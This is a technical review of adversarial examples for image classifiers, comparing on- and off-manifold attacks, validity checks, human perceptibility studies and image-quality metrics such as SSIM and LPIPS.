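Shamir and colleagues also argue that networks develop especially steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold. The comparison with noise offers little support for this, because the PGD perturbation was closer to perpendicular than random noise only on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it was much further from perpendicular than the noise. The large number of off-manifold directions seems to explain most of the difference in distance.

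The on-manifold distances are somewhat too high, because the on-manifold search took steps ten times as long as the off-manifold search and stopped only after crossing the boundary. Even if the average on-manifold example for CIFAR-10 overshot by a whole step of 1.2, it would still be 0.67 away, more than twice as far as the off-manifold examples.

The autoencoder is a bigger limitation. Its reconstructed CIFAR-10 images had an MSE of 0.0001, which is an L2 distance of 0.55 from the originals. Shamir and colleagues also report an average L2 distance of 7.88 for the same images, so at least one figure is wrong. Either error is larger than the 0.305 perturbation, so the method can estimate the manifold's direction near a seed but not its exact position. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Shamir and colleagues trained the autoencoder on only two classes. Their sheets also have far more dimensions than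 Pope and colleagues estimated for these datasets. Extra dimensions make an on-manifold search easier, so the true distances along the manifold may be longer than reported.

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, by Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. Its main experiment compares ordinary PGD with PGD in the latent space of a generative model, which is the model's compressed representation. The table shows the accuracy remaining under each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

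| Dataset | Training of the classifier | PGD on pixels | PGD in latent space |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 38.9% | 7.2% |

For ordinary classifiers, the latent attack was stronger than PGD only on CIFAR-10. The large differences were for classifiers trained against small pixel changes, but that comparison is uneven because PGD had to stay within the usual norm ball, while the latent attack had a limit on its latent values but none on the pixels. Training on latent examples didn't protect against ordinary PGD either. PGD reduced accuracy to 2.1%, 3.2% and 0.03% on the three datasets, so the two attacks evidently exploit different weaknesses.

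A second experiment gave on-manifold and off-manifold attacks the same L2 limit of 0.5. For each CIFAR-10 class, Xiao and colleagues found the directions in which the training images vary most and least. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 12% when PGD was restricted to the 500 directions of greatest variation (on-manifold), to 22% with the 500 of least variation (off-manifold), and to 5% with all 3,072 directions. For an adversarially trained classifier, the off-manifold attack is stronger according to the accuracies printed in the text but weaker according to the conclusion, so that result is hard to use.

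Xiao and colleagues' findings for ordinary classifiers are compatible with those of Shamir and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues compared equal numbers of directions, whereas in the dimpled manifold work the off-manifold search could combine 2,944 directions and the on-manifold search only 128. A typical direction along the manifold may well affect the model more than a typical direction off it, but the shortest route to a mistake can still leave the manifold because so many more directions lead off it. The 500 directions of greatest variation are also a loose estimate of the manifold, because they form a flat space that has many more dimensions than the data seem to have and contains broad patches of colour that no photograph would show.

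### Three checks and how they go wrong

After running an MSE-guided search, a tester can check the resulting images against an estimate of the data manifold. The common checks produce different errors.

| Check | What it tends to pass wrongly | What it tends to reject wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Faint noise, and plain images that are easy to rebuild | Detailed or unusual real images |
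| Likelihood under a generative model | Images with smooth, blurry changes | Cluttered or grainy photographs |
| Distance to a subspace fitted to neighbours | Blends of two neighbouring images | Realistic changes that no neighbour shows |

Reconstruction error is the distance between an image and an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The autoencoder has learned to rebuild images like its training data, so a large error suggests that an image is unlike that data. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) examines two ways to set the threshold above which an image is rejected. SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on training images and lets the tester choose a false-alarm rate, which is roughly the share of real images it will reject. DAIV also needs a set of images known to be invalid, and chooses the threshold that best separates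 the two sets. If the errors of the two sets overlap, DAIV raises many false alarms.

Riccio and Tonella compared these methods with the judgements of 220 people and found 78% agreement. The methods had trouble with richly detailed datasets, and with simple images that differed from the training data but were still recognisable to people. The people judged whether they could confidently label each image, which is a looser requirement than lying on the manifold. For example, a digit with grey specks in its background would meet this looser requirement.

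Faint perturbations are hard to detect with this check because the autoencoder's own error hides them. For the CIFAR-10 autoencoder with an MSE of 0.0001, the L2 error is 0.55. Suppose it completely removes an off-manifold perturbation of length 0.305 that is at a right angle to this error. The total error rises only to √(0.55² + 0.305²), or about 0.63. A single threshold for all images would probably miss this increase, because reconstruction error varies more than that between ordinary photographs. Comparing each altered image with its own seed is better, because it shows the 30% rise in MSE. The near-perfect validity scores of Huang and colleagues' genetic search came from an autoencoder-based test, so they are weak evidence that its images are on-manifold.

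A likelihood check trains a generative model on real images and rejects any altered image to which the model gives too low a probability. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial examples had low probability under such a model. Noise from PGD makes an image less smooth, so one would expect this result from models that give smoother images higher probability. With such models, however, an attack that blurs the image may raise its probability and pass the check. Here too the tester should compare the image with its seed, and also with a copy of the seed carrying random noise of the same length as the attack's perturbation. If both altered copies score equally badly, the check has detected only noise, not anything specific to the attack.

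The neighbour check needs no trained network. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, Stutz and colleagues used it like this:

1. Find the 50 training images nearest to the seed.
2. Subtract the seed from each of them. The 50 differences span a flat subspace through the seed.
3. Use least squares to find the point in that subspace closest to the altered image.
4. Measure the distance between that point and the altered image.

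PGD perturbations were again almost perpendicular to the estimated manifold, and examples from an on-manifold search lay closer to it. But the nearest photographs in a dataset are usually far apart, so a flat subspace through them doesn't follow the manifold's curves. The subspace contains the average of two dog pictures, which looks like a double exposure, but may not contain a slightly shifted copy of the seed.

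Fifty directions are also very few in a large pixel space. In CIFAR-10, a random perturbation would have 99% of its length outside the subspace, so nearly every change would look off-manifold by raw distance. A tester should report the distance relative to that of random noise, as Shamir and colleagues did with their length ratio.

A tester can find out how far to trust a check by first running it on images whose manifold is known. Koulakis and Seibold provide two such collections, one of simple shapes and one of photographed objects. Each object varies in three or four known ways, with images at closely spaced steps along each. Working on these collections is only a minimum requirement for a check, because ordinary photographs vary in many more ways. If the search for adversarial examples uses a check to choose images, the tester needs a different one to judge the result.

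### Searching the latent space of a generative model

A search can avoid most off-manifold images by changing a generative model's compressed numbers instead of pixels. Stutz and colleagues solve this problem:

maximise loss( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ) while no entry of ζ exceeds η

Here z is the compressed version of the seed, dec is the decoder, and ζ is the change. Gradients pass through the classifier and the decoder, so the search works like PGD but over ten numbers instead of 784. In one example on clothing images, the search removed the collar from a pullover. The search doesn't use MSE, although a tester can compute it afterwards.

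Each step takes only slightly more computation than a step of ordinary PGD if the decoder is small. Most of the work is in training the generative model, and Stutz and colleagues trained one for every class. The model's quality limits the results, because the images lie on its manifold by construction but may not lie on the manifold of real data. Some of their altered letters had irregular shapes that the true manifold doesn't contain, and most of their on-manifold faces were not very realistic.

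The decoder also changes the image before the search begins, because it never rebuilds the seed exactly. If the classifier mislabels the rebuilt seed, the decoder caused the error. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) therefore starts only from seeds that the classifier still labels correctly after the decoder rebuilds them.

Searching over only a few latent numbers may also be too restrictive. According to *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a search over k latent numbers can reach a region of at most k dimensions, which may contain no adversarial example within a small norm ball around the seed. The paper's method instead generates two images and adds their difference to the seed, which preserves the seed's fine detail and allows up to 2k dimensions. But because the manifold is curved, adding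 the difference between two images elsewhere on it can move the seed off the manifold.

A latent search is more likely than a pixel search to change an image's true label. On-manifold adversarial examples tend to be farther from the original, and moving along the manifold can turn one kind of object into another. In Shamir and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the average on-manifold example was 3.68 from its seed, farther than the 2.83 that Goodfellow measured between a 4 and a 9. One of their on-manifold perturbations added a loop to the top of a 7, making it look more like a 9. Another shortened an aeroplane's wings and recoloured it to look like a bird.

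Stutz and colleagues guard against this by using a decoder trained on only one class, and Xiao and colleagues by specifying which class the model should generate. Neither method guarantees the label, because a model trained only on 5s can still generate an image that people read as a 6. Riccio and Tonella found that valid generated images did not always keep their expected label. In the 2024 benchmark, people therefore judge separately whether an image is valid and whether it still shows what the seed showed.

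Diffusion models produce better images but need much more computation. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) starts from random noise and removes it over 1,000 steps, while the target classifier's gradient pushes the image towards a chosen wrong label. The method can also copy important regions from a reference photograph. The whole process runs three times, with two passes through the diffusion model per step, or about 6,000 passes for one seed. The method doesn't restrict the image to a norm ball, and the true label is correct only if the diffusion model generates the requested class.

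On ImageNet, ScoreAdv fooled the network it had access to 97.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% for PGD. Its images also had better scores, with a PSNR of 30.8 dB against 23.9 dB, an SSIM of 0.83 against 0.65 and an FID of 44.9 against 72.7. These scores don't measure distance to the manifold, and the PSNR comparison depends on how much PGD is allowed to change the image. A PSNR of 23.9 dB means PGD changed a typical pixel value by about 16/255, well above the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255. At that radius, PGD's PSNR would be at least 36.1 dB, which is better than ScoreAdv's average.

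Some diffusion attacks steer images towards the region where two classes meet. *NatADiff* (2025) generated adversarial images for 12 pairs of true and target classes and plotted their features beside those of real photographs. The adversarial images formed clusters between the two classes. An image from such a cluster may be realistic but still leave people unsure what it shows, so a tester cannot assume that the model's answer is wrong.

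### Returning to the manifold during the search

Another approach searches in pixel space and repeatedly pulls the image back towards the manifold. The order of these steps matters. In the two-dimensional example, if the search first goes to the nearest boundary point, (0.0099, 0.0990), and then projects it onto the axis, it arrives at (0.0099, 0), where the model classifies the image correctly again. Each repetition covers only 1/101 of the remaining distance, so getting halfway to the on-axis adversarial point takes about 70 repetitions. Shamir and colleagues avoid this by first projecting the gradient onto the manifold and then taking a full-length step in that direction.

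Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, alternate between attacking the input with several PGD steps and projecting it with several denoising steps of a diffusion model, which move it towards the diffusion model's training data. After every denoising step, they also correct the input to reduce any violation of known rules.

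They tested the attack on records of loan applications, whose entries must satisfy six equations. The total squared violation of these equations was 1.84, compared with 29.9 for PGD, so violations were typically about four times smaller. The attack also reduced the classifier's accuracy to 39.8%, compared with 46.6% for PGD. Another attack designed for such data reduced accuracy to 30.8%, but its total squared violation was 157.8.

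Photographs have no such equations, so the method would have to rely on the diffusion model alone, and the tester couldn't measure the remaining error in the same way. The denoising steps also add computation to every cycle. Dogoulis and colleagues warn that the projection can settle on a poor solution if it starts too far from the manifold, so it would be sensible to project after only a few small PGD steps. Even then, the projection can change what a picture shows, so the tester needs to recheck the altered image's label and its distance from the seed.

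*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (September 2026) keeps the norm ball but adds an "anchoring" step before each gradient computation. This step passes the altered image through an operation meant to remove off-manifold noise. The default operation is resizing, but a denoising network or a diffusion model can be used instead. A three-round warm-up also finds a better starting perturbation. With the warm-up, an attack needs at least 22 gradient computations, compared with ten for PGD.

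The method is meant to fool networks other than the one used in the search. In tests on 5,000 ImageNet images and 12 other networks, it raised PGD's average success rate from 15.2% to 28.6%. Anchoring without the warm-up reached 20.2%. Some diffusion models added another four to five percentage points but took longer.

These results don't establish that the images are closer to the manifold. The main experiments measure how often the images fool other networks, and attackers already used random resizing to achieve that without reference to manifolds. The search also returns the seed plus the perturbation without a final pass through the anchoring step, so the off-manifold part of the perturbation can remain. The cap of 0.03 on the change to each pixel value makes the label less likely to change than in an unrestricted latent search. It also excludes most of the larger changes that an on-manifold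 search could find, such as a missing collar or a longer pen stroke.

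## Checking the metrics against human judgement

None of the checks on the data manifold involves a human observer, so a tester who cares how an image looks has to ask people. Their answers depend on which question they are asked. Some researchers ask what the image shows, some ask whether it differs from an original beside it, and some show it alone and ask whether it looks edited.

### Early studies of closeness and likeness

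In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked separately whether a distance limit is necessary and whether it is sufficient. The limit is necessary if every image that looks like the seed falls within it. Otherwise, a search will miss some adversarial examples that nobody would notice. The limit is sufficient if every image within it looks like the seed. Otherwise, a search can return images that look different from the seed and may even deserve another label.

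A slightly rotated or shifted image can look like its original even when the distance between them is large. Sharif and colleagues give two examples, 32 by 32 pictures of a dog and a horse that fool a network after such a change. Both are at least 15.83 from their originals by L2 distance, over 30 times the usual CIFAR-10 radius.

To test sufficiency, the researchers ran three online studies with 399 people in total. Each person chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. The researchers didn't ask about likeness directly because two pictures can be alike in many ways. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool only a network, and a third saw images altered to fool people too. The table gives the average share of correct labels.

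| Distance measure | Dataset | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels changed | MNIST | 4–5% on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the MNIST study, a researcher redrew digits by hand in an image editor. For the CIFAR-10 studies, a program made two groups of altered images, favouring high SSIM in one and low SSIM in the other.

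The L2 study also provides evidence for SSIM. Every altered image was at an L2 distance of exactly 6 from its original, which is a PSNR of 19.3 dB, so MSE and PSNR could not distinguish the high-SSIM images from the low-SSIM ones. People labelled 89% of the high-SSIM images correctly but only 57% of the low-SSIM ones.

These changes are far larger than most searches now allow. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual radius of 0.5, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that a lower limit might be enough, but it could also exclude adversarial examples that people label correctly.

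They found that SSIM can be low for images of the same thing and high for images of different things. The rotated horse had an SSIM of only 0.36 with its original. Photographs of two different animals scored 0.89, and a portrait scored 0.95 with another person's face swapped in. Noisy copies of the same two originals scored lower, at 0.77 and 0.87. These are hand-picked cases, and a small norm ball would exclude both the second animal and the swapped face. But it would also exclude the rotated horse, and adding an SSIM limit cannot readmit it, because a second requirement can only exclude more images.

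In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) compared 15 quality metrics and three pixel distances with average human ratings of adversarial images. They altered 12 ImageNet photographs with six attacks at five strengths each, which gave 360 images. Eighteen people saw each altered image beside its original and rated the difference from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

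Rank correlation is 1 when a metric and the raters put the images in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The reported rank correlation for SSIM was 0.939. The highest reported was 0.973, for Most Apparent Distortion, another full-reference metric.

The wide range of perturbation strengths makes such high values easier to reach. For one attack, the cap on pixel changes ran from 0.002 to 0.4. Nearly any metric can separate those two extremes, but a search inside one norm ball compares images of similar strength. The rating scale also gave every invisible perturbation the same top score, so the ratings could not show which of two was fainter.

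### A larger study of pixel perturbations

Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, tried to extend the scale to changes that people hardly see. They altered 400 photographs with twelve attacks, most of them at several strengths, and kept the 10,586 images that fooled the network. Sixty observers, in four groups of 15, rated them as follows:

1. Look at the original and the altered image side by side for five seconds.
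2. If a difference is visible, give a score from 0 to just under 80, depending on how annoying it is.
3. Otherwise, open a greyscale map of the differences between the two images, magnified 5 times. Increase the magnification to 10, 15 and 20 until the perturbation becomes visible.
4. Give 80 if it appears at 5 times, 85 at 10, 90 at 15 and 95 at 20. Give 100 if it never appears.

Scores of 80 and above depend on how visible the perturbation is in a magnified map of pixel differences. This separates faint perturbations from very faint ones, but it probably favours metrics that measure pixel differences, such as PSNR.

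Liu and colleagues also discarded any score outside the 95% confidence interval of an image's average. That interval measures the uncertainty in the average rather than the spread of individual scores, so with 15 observers it extends only about half a standard deviation to either side. If the scores follow a bell curve, the rule discards about nine of the 15, and each final average may be based on only about six people's scores.

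The table compares several metrics with the final scores. Linear correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

| Metric | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| L2 distance | 0.741 | 0.885 |
| SSIM | 0.748 | 0.827 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 0.698 | 0.853 |
| L-infinity distance | 0.292 | 0.657 |
| Model trained on these ratings | 0.984 | 0.978 |
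| Same model, trained on another dataset | 0.873 | 0.875 |

PSNR and L2 distance had the same rank correlation with human judgement, as expected, and it was higher than SSIM's. L-infinity distance did much worse, partly because some of the attacks change a few pixels drastically and others change many pixels slightly.

PSNR can still be clearly misleading when used to compare different kinds of attack. One image with visible noise had a PSNR of 28.4 dB and an average human score of 33 out of 100. Another, from an attack that also shifts parts of the picture slightly, had a lower PSNR of 27.4 dB but a higher average human score of 58.

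The trained model compares features that two existing networks extract from the original and the altered image. It gives more weight to patches where the perturbation is strong and to patches that matter more in the original, then averages the patch scores. Liu and colleagues trained it on 60% of the data and tested it on 20%, with different original photographs in each part.

The same twelve attacks appeared in training and testing, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do on a new attack. When Liu and colleagues trained it instead on TID2013, a standard collection of images with ordinary distortions such as blur and compression, it did no better than PSNR. Its advantage therefore comes mainly from training on ratings of these particular attacks.

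The model's score can also be inflated by a further perturbation of at most 0.005 per pixel value. Perturbations chosen to do this raised the score by an average of 9 to 20 points out of 100. A search guided by this model could inflate the score in the same way, so Liu and colleagues recommend simple metrics for the search and trained ones for judging the result.

### Six attacks that people could spot

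Attackers rarely show people the original, so showing each image alone is a more realistic test. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks on ImageNet photographs this way with 346 people. Each person rated 50 unaltered images and 50 altered by one attack, on a five-point scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The main task included six attention checks, such as a badly corrupted photograph that any attentive person would call modified. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more.

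They also removed photographs with watermarks, filters or coloured borders from the unaltered set, because people might reasonably call those modified. The network under attack had been trained to resist perturbations of up to 4/255, which forced the attacks to make larger changes.

| Attack | What it mainly changes | Fooled the network | Average rating, altered | Average rating, unaltered | Gap |
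|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Hue and saturation of the whole image | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colours of selected regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colours of objects and background | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DA | Edges and textures, with a diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Sharpness and background, with a diffusion model | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
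| ACA | Most of the image, with a diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

For all six attacks, people on average rated the images as modified. Images from AdvPP, the method by Zhang and colleagues that samples from a product of two densities, came closest to passing as unmodified, but they rarely fooled this network. NCF fooled the network most often, but people found its images the least convincing.

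Fazlija and colleagues later tested a seventh attack with 50 more people. It did about as well as AdvPP, with a gap of 1.01. The attack was designed to fool networks it had no access to, and only 108 of its 2,966 images fooled this network.

Ratings of unaltered photographs also varied between studies, from 1.03 when shown with NCF's images to 0.49 when shown with the seventh attack's. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that subtler alterations made people doubt the real photographs too. Raters also spent around 23 minutes on the whole task for AdvPP and ACA, instead of 18 or 19. An altered image's rating is therefore hard to interpret without the ratings of unaltered images from the same session.

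### Testing for equivalence

Finding no statistically significant difference between ratings of altered and unaltered images doesn't show that people can't tell them apart, though researchers often conclude that it does. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero, and a small or noisy study will seldom produce surprising data even when the difference is large.

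Suppose a small study finds a gap of 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.3. The gap is 1.7 standard errors from zero, so it isn't significant at the usual 5% level. But the data are compatible with a true gap of about 1.1, nearly the size of the gap for AdvPP. A researcher who treated non-significance as proof of no gap could make almost any attack look imperceptible by recruiting fewer people.

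An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the images differ by more than some margin, and the data have to rule that out. Fazlija and colleagues use two one-sided tests:

1. Choose the largest gap that would still count as practically the same. They allow 0.2 points in either direction.
2. Test whether the data rule out that unaltered images score at least 0.2 higher.
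3. Test whether the data rule out that altered images score at least 0.2 higher.
4. Conclude that the two kinds are equivalent only if both tests are significant.

This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. A gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05 passes, since the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.13. A gap of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.02 also passes, even though the difference would be highly significant in an ordinary test. The images in the earlier example, with a gap of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.3, fail.

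Participants saw different random selections of images, so Fazlija and colleagues first fitted a statistical model that allows for some people being stricter than others and some images being harder to judge. All six attacks then failed the test in step 2, with p-values that rounded to 1.000. The researchers take this failure as evidence that people can tell the images apart. Their conclusion is right, although failing to prove equivalence doesn't by itself prove a difference. With p-values so close to 1, a test in the opposite direction, for a gap larger than 0.2, would be highly significant.

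The margin of 0.2 comes from the ratings of unaltered images. Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 people for each of the three colour attacks. The average rating of real photographs varied by up to about 0.37 between groups in the same study, so a difference of 0.2 either way is within normal variation. This makes the margin statistically reasonable, but it does not show whether an observer would notice a difference of that size.

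An average can also hide a few bad images. If 93% of the altered images scored the same as real ones and the other 7% scored 2.5 points lower, the average gap would be 0.175. With a large enough sample, researchers would call the attack imperceptible even though one in 14 of the altered images was obviously edited. The spread of scores for individual images would reveal this.

### How well metrics predicted the ratings

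Fazlija and colleagues also compared 15 full-reference metrics with the average rating of each altered image, separately for each attack. TOPIQ, a neural network trained to judge image quality, matched the ratings best overall. The table gives rank correlations, with signs set so that a positive value means agreement with people. The unfamiliar names there are other full-reference metrics. The number of ratings per image is an average, calculated from the numbers of participants and rated images.

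| Attack | Ratings per image | Best metric | TOPIQ | Worst metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 8.8 | TOPIQ, 0.459 | 0.459 | SSIM, 0.071 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | PieAPP, 0.169 | −0.057 | VIF, −0.087 |
| NCF | 1.7 | PSNR, 0.149 | 0.127 | WaDIQaM, 0.029 |
| DA | 2.2 | TOPIQ, 0.267 | 0.267 | CW-SSIM, 0.005 |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | TOPIQ, 0.097 | 0.097 | CW-SSIM, −0.156 |
| ACA | 2.3 | TOPIQ, 0.135 | 0.135 | CW-SSIM, 0.039 |

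TOPIQ's correlation with human judgement exceeded 0.3 for only one attack. SSIM was the worst of the 15 metrics for SemAdv. PSNR was the best for NCF, but its correlation was 0.149. These correlations are far below the 0.8 to 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found for SSIM and PSNR.

Some of the drop comes from the design of the study. With fewer than two ratings per image for NCF, the averages are so noisy that even a perfect metric would correlate poorly with them. NCF's images also scored close to the bottom of the scale, which left little variation to predict. The raters never saw the originals, which full-reference metrics use for comparison. A wall that changes from white to pale green may look natural to those raters even though every pixel on it has changed.

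For AdvPP, no metric had a correlation above 0.097 with the human ratings. Noise in the ratings can't explain this, since each image had about ten. For images like these, the metrics would be almost useless for picking out the ones people find most convincing.

Scores for whole sets of images seemed to do even worse. Fazlija and colleagues calculated the Fréchet distance, the formula behind FID, using features from a newer network. NCF had by far the best score, 147, and AdvPP had the worst, 1,865, which was nearly the reverse of the human ranking. But NCF produced about 2,700 adversarial images and AdvPP about 240, and this distance tends to be higher for smaller sets. A fair comparison would use the same number of images for every attack, made from the same originals.

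### A language model as a first screen

A study with 50 participants costs about £215, or $293, including payments to people who fail the checks. Fazlija and colleagues therefore tried GPT-4o as a cheaper first judge. They gave it instructions based on the participants' instructions, showed it one image at a time and asked for a rating from −2 to +2. At June 2025 prices, this cost about $0.0017 per image, or $4.90 for 2,966 images.

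In the table, GPT-4o is correct if it gives an unaltered image a positive rating or an altered image a negative one.

| Images | Average rating, people | Average rating, GPT-4o | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.87 | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| SemAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| DA | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% |
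| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5% |

GPT-4o flagged most images from four of the attacks but missed most of AdvPP's, which people on average rated as modified. If GPT-4o flags most of an attack's images, the tester can fix the attack before paying for a human study. But people may still notice changes in images that GPT-4o doesn't flag.

GPT-4o is old, and a newer model may do better. Fazlija and colleagues released their images with the human ratings, so a tester who switches models can run the new one on those images first.

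### How visible small pixel noise is

These results apply mainly to large changes of colour and content. The attacks were not limited to a norm ball in pixel space, and participants were told to look for filters, recolouring and unusual edges as well as noise. The participants were younger than the general population, with a median age of 29. They used their own screens, and faint noise may be harder to see on a dim or low-resolution display.

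Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, studied much smaller changes. They asked 330 people to judge whether photographs of birds, 224 by 224 pixels, had been perturbed. Each person saw 50 images, one at a time. These were ten photographs in five versions each, one unaltered and the others with perturbations of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

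People almost always missed the faintest perturbations, at 1/255. Most people noticed them at 4/255, the usual ImageNet radius, and more than 80% did at 8/255. Capping the change to each pixel value at these levels guarantees a PSNR of at least 48.1 dB at 1/255, 36.1 dB at 4/255 and 30.1 dB at 8/255.

Changes were easier to spot in this test than they would be in a normal encounter with an altered image. Participants had seen an example of strong noise beforehand, knew what to look for, and could compare a photograph with other versions they remembered. Many still missed the changes at 1/255, which is good evidence that such changes are hard to see. The detection rate at 8/255 probably overstates how many people would notice the changes without being warned.

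These results suggest that MSE-guided searches can fool ordinary networks with invisible changes. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack had a median PSNR of about 55 dB against an ordinary network, well above the minimum for changes of up to 1/255. Against an adversarially trained network, the figure was 38 dB, only slightly above the minimum for changes of up to 4/255. The comparison is rough because CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than the bird photographs. Huang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.03, or nearly 8/255, on the same dataset, so their changes could well have been visible, depending on how much of that allowance the search used.

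Other studies found much lower detection rates at the same strength. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, a 2026 paper on attacks against vision-language models, participants sorted 25 perturbed and 25 clean images. They identified 27.4% of the perturbed images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. They also mislabelled more of the clean images at the lower strength, so they were partly guessing.

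The type of attack seems to matter as much as the cap. In a second test from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, ten people saw images from four attacks, all capped at 16/255, and picked the half that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Since everyone had to choose half, these figures show which attacks looked more perturbed than others, but not how often people would notice the changes unprompted.

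The subject of the picture and the viewing conditions also affect whether people notice the noise. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports an error rate of 65% when people looked for noise of 4/255 on photographs of faces. Most people noticed noise of that strength on birds. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts reviewed physical adversarial examples and chose 16/255 as an imperceptible level for one attack. They decided by majority vote, so a level could pass even if two of the six saw the noise.

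SSIM can't establish whether people will see a perturbation at a particular cap. *RAID* (2025), which presents a set of images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average SSIM of 0.85 at a cap of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. *RAID* deliberately doesn't call any of these perturbations imperceptible, because a lower measured distortion doesn't show that people can't see it.

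### Testing the images from a particular search

With results this varied, a tester who wants to call a set of images imperceptible needs to show those images to people. For small pixel noise, the test could work like this:

1. Divide the seeds at random for each participant. Show half of them unaltered and half altered, so that nobody sees two versions of the same picture.
2. Show one image at a time, at a fixed size, and ask whether it is altered.
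3. Include a third set with random noise at the same PSNR as the adversarial images. If people notice the adversarial images more often, the pattern of the perturbation is making it visible, not just its size.
4. Record how often people flag altered images and how often they flag unaltered ones. Someone who calls everything altered would detect every adversarial example without being able to see any of them.
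5. Run an equivalence test on the difference between those two rates, with a margin chosen in advance.

A strict margin requires many judgements. Suppose people flag 20% of both altered and unaltered images, and the tester wants a 90% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than five percentage points. This takes about 1,400 judgements of each kind of image, or 28 of each from 50 people. The number needed is probably somewhat higher, because judgements from the same person tend to be alike.

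If the aim is only to give each altered image its seed's label, the test can be simpler. One group of people labels the altered images and another labels the seeds, as in the studies by Sharif and colleagues.

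## Choosing further metrics and reporting the result

Human tests are slow, so most researchers support claims about image quality with additional automatic metrics. The most useful ones correct a particular fault in MSE, PSNR or SSIM, though some introduce new faults.

### LPIPS, CIEDE2000 and TOPIQ

Blurring a picture changes its appearance a great deal but its L2 distance only a little, and a slight sideways shift can lower SSIM sharply although people hardly notice it. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) to match human judgement better on changes like these. It compares the features that an image network computes from the two pictures, as follows:

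1. Pass both images through a trained network, such as AlexNet or VGG, and keep the outputs of several layers. Each position in a layer has a list of features.
2. Scale every list to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's features from the other's, multiply each difference by a learned weight, and square the results.
4. Add up the squares at each position, average over the positions in each layer, and add the layers together.

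LPIPS = Σ over layers (1 / HW) Σ over positions ‖ w ⊙ (ŷ − ŷ′) ‖²

H and W are the height and width of the layer, ŷ and ŷ′ are the scaled features of the two images, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Identical images score 0.

The weights are fitted to human choices. People saw a small patch of a photograph with two distorted versions and picked the version closer to the original. L2 distance and SSIM each matched these choices about 63% of the time. Features from three networks matched them 67% to 69% of the time, even before anyone fitted the weights. People are only 73.9% consistent with each other, so the best of these networks closed about half the gap between L2 or SSIM and human consistency.

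CIEDE2000 is a standard formula for perceived colour difference. It converts each pixel to lightness, chroma (strength of colour) and hue, and combines the differences:

ΔE = √( (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R (ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H) )

The S terms adjust for how easily people notice a change in each part of the colour range, and R is a correction that matters mainly for blues. By a common rule of thumb, the smallest visible difference between two plain patches is about 1. To score a whole image, testers usually average the difference over its pixels.

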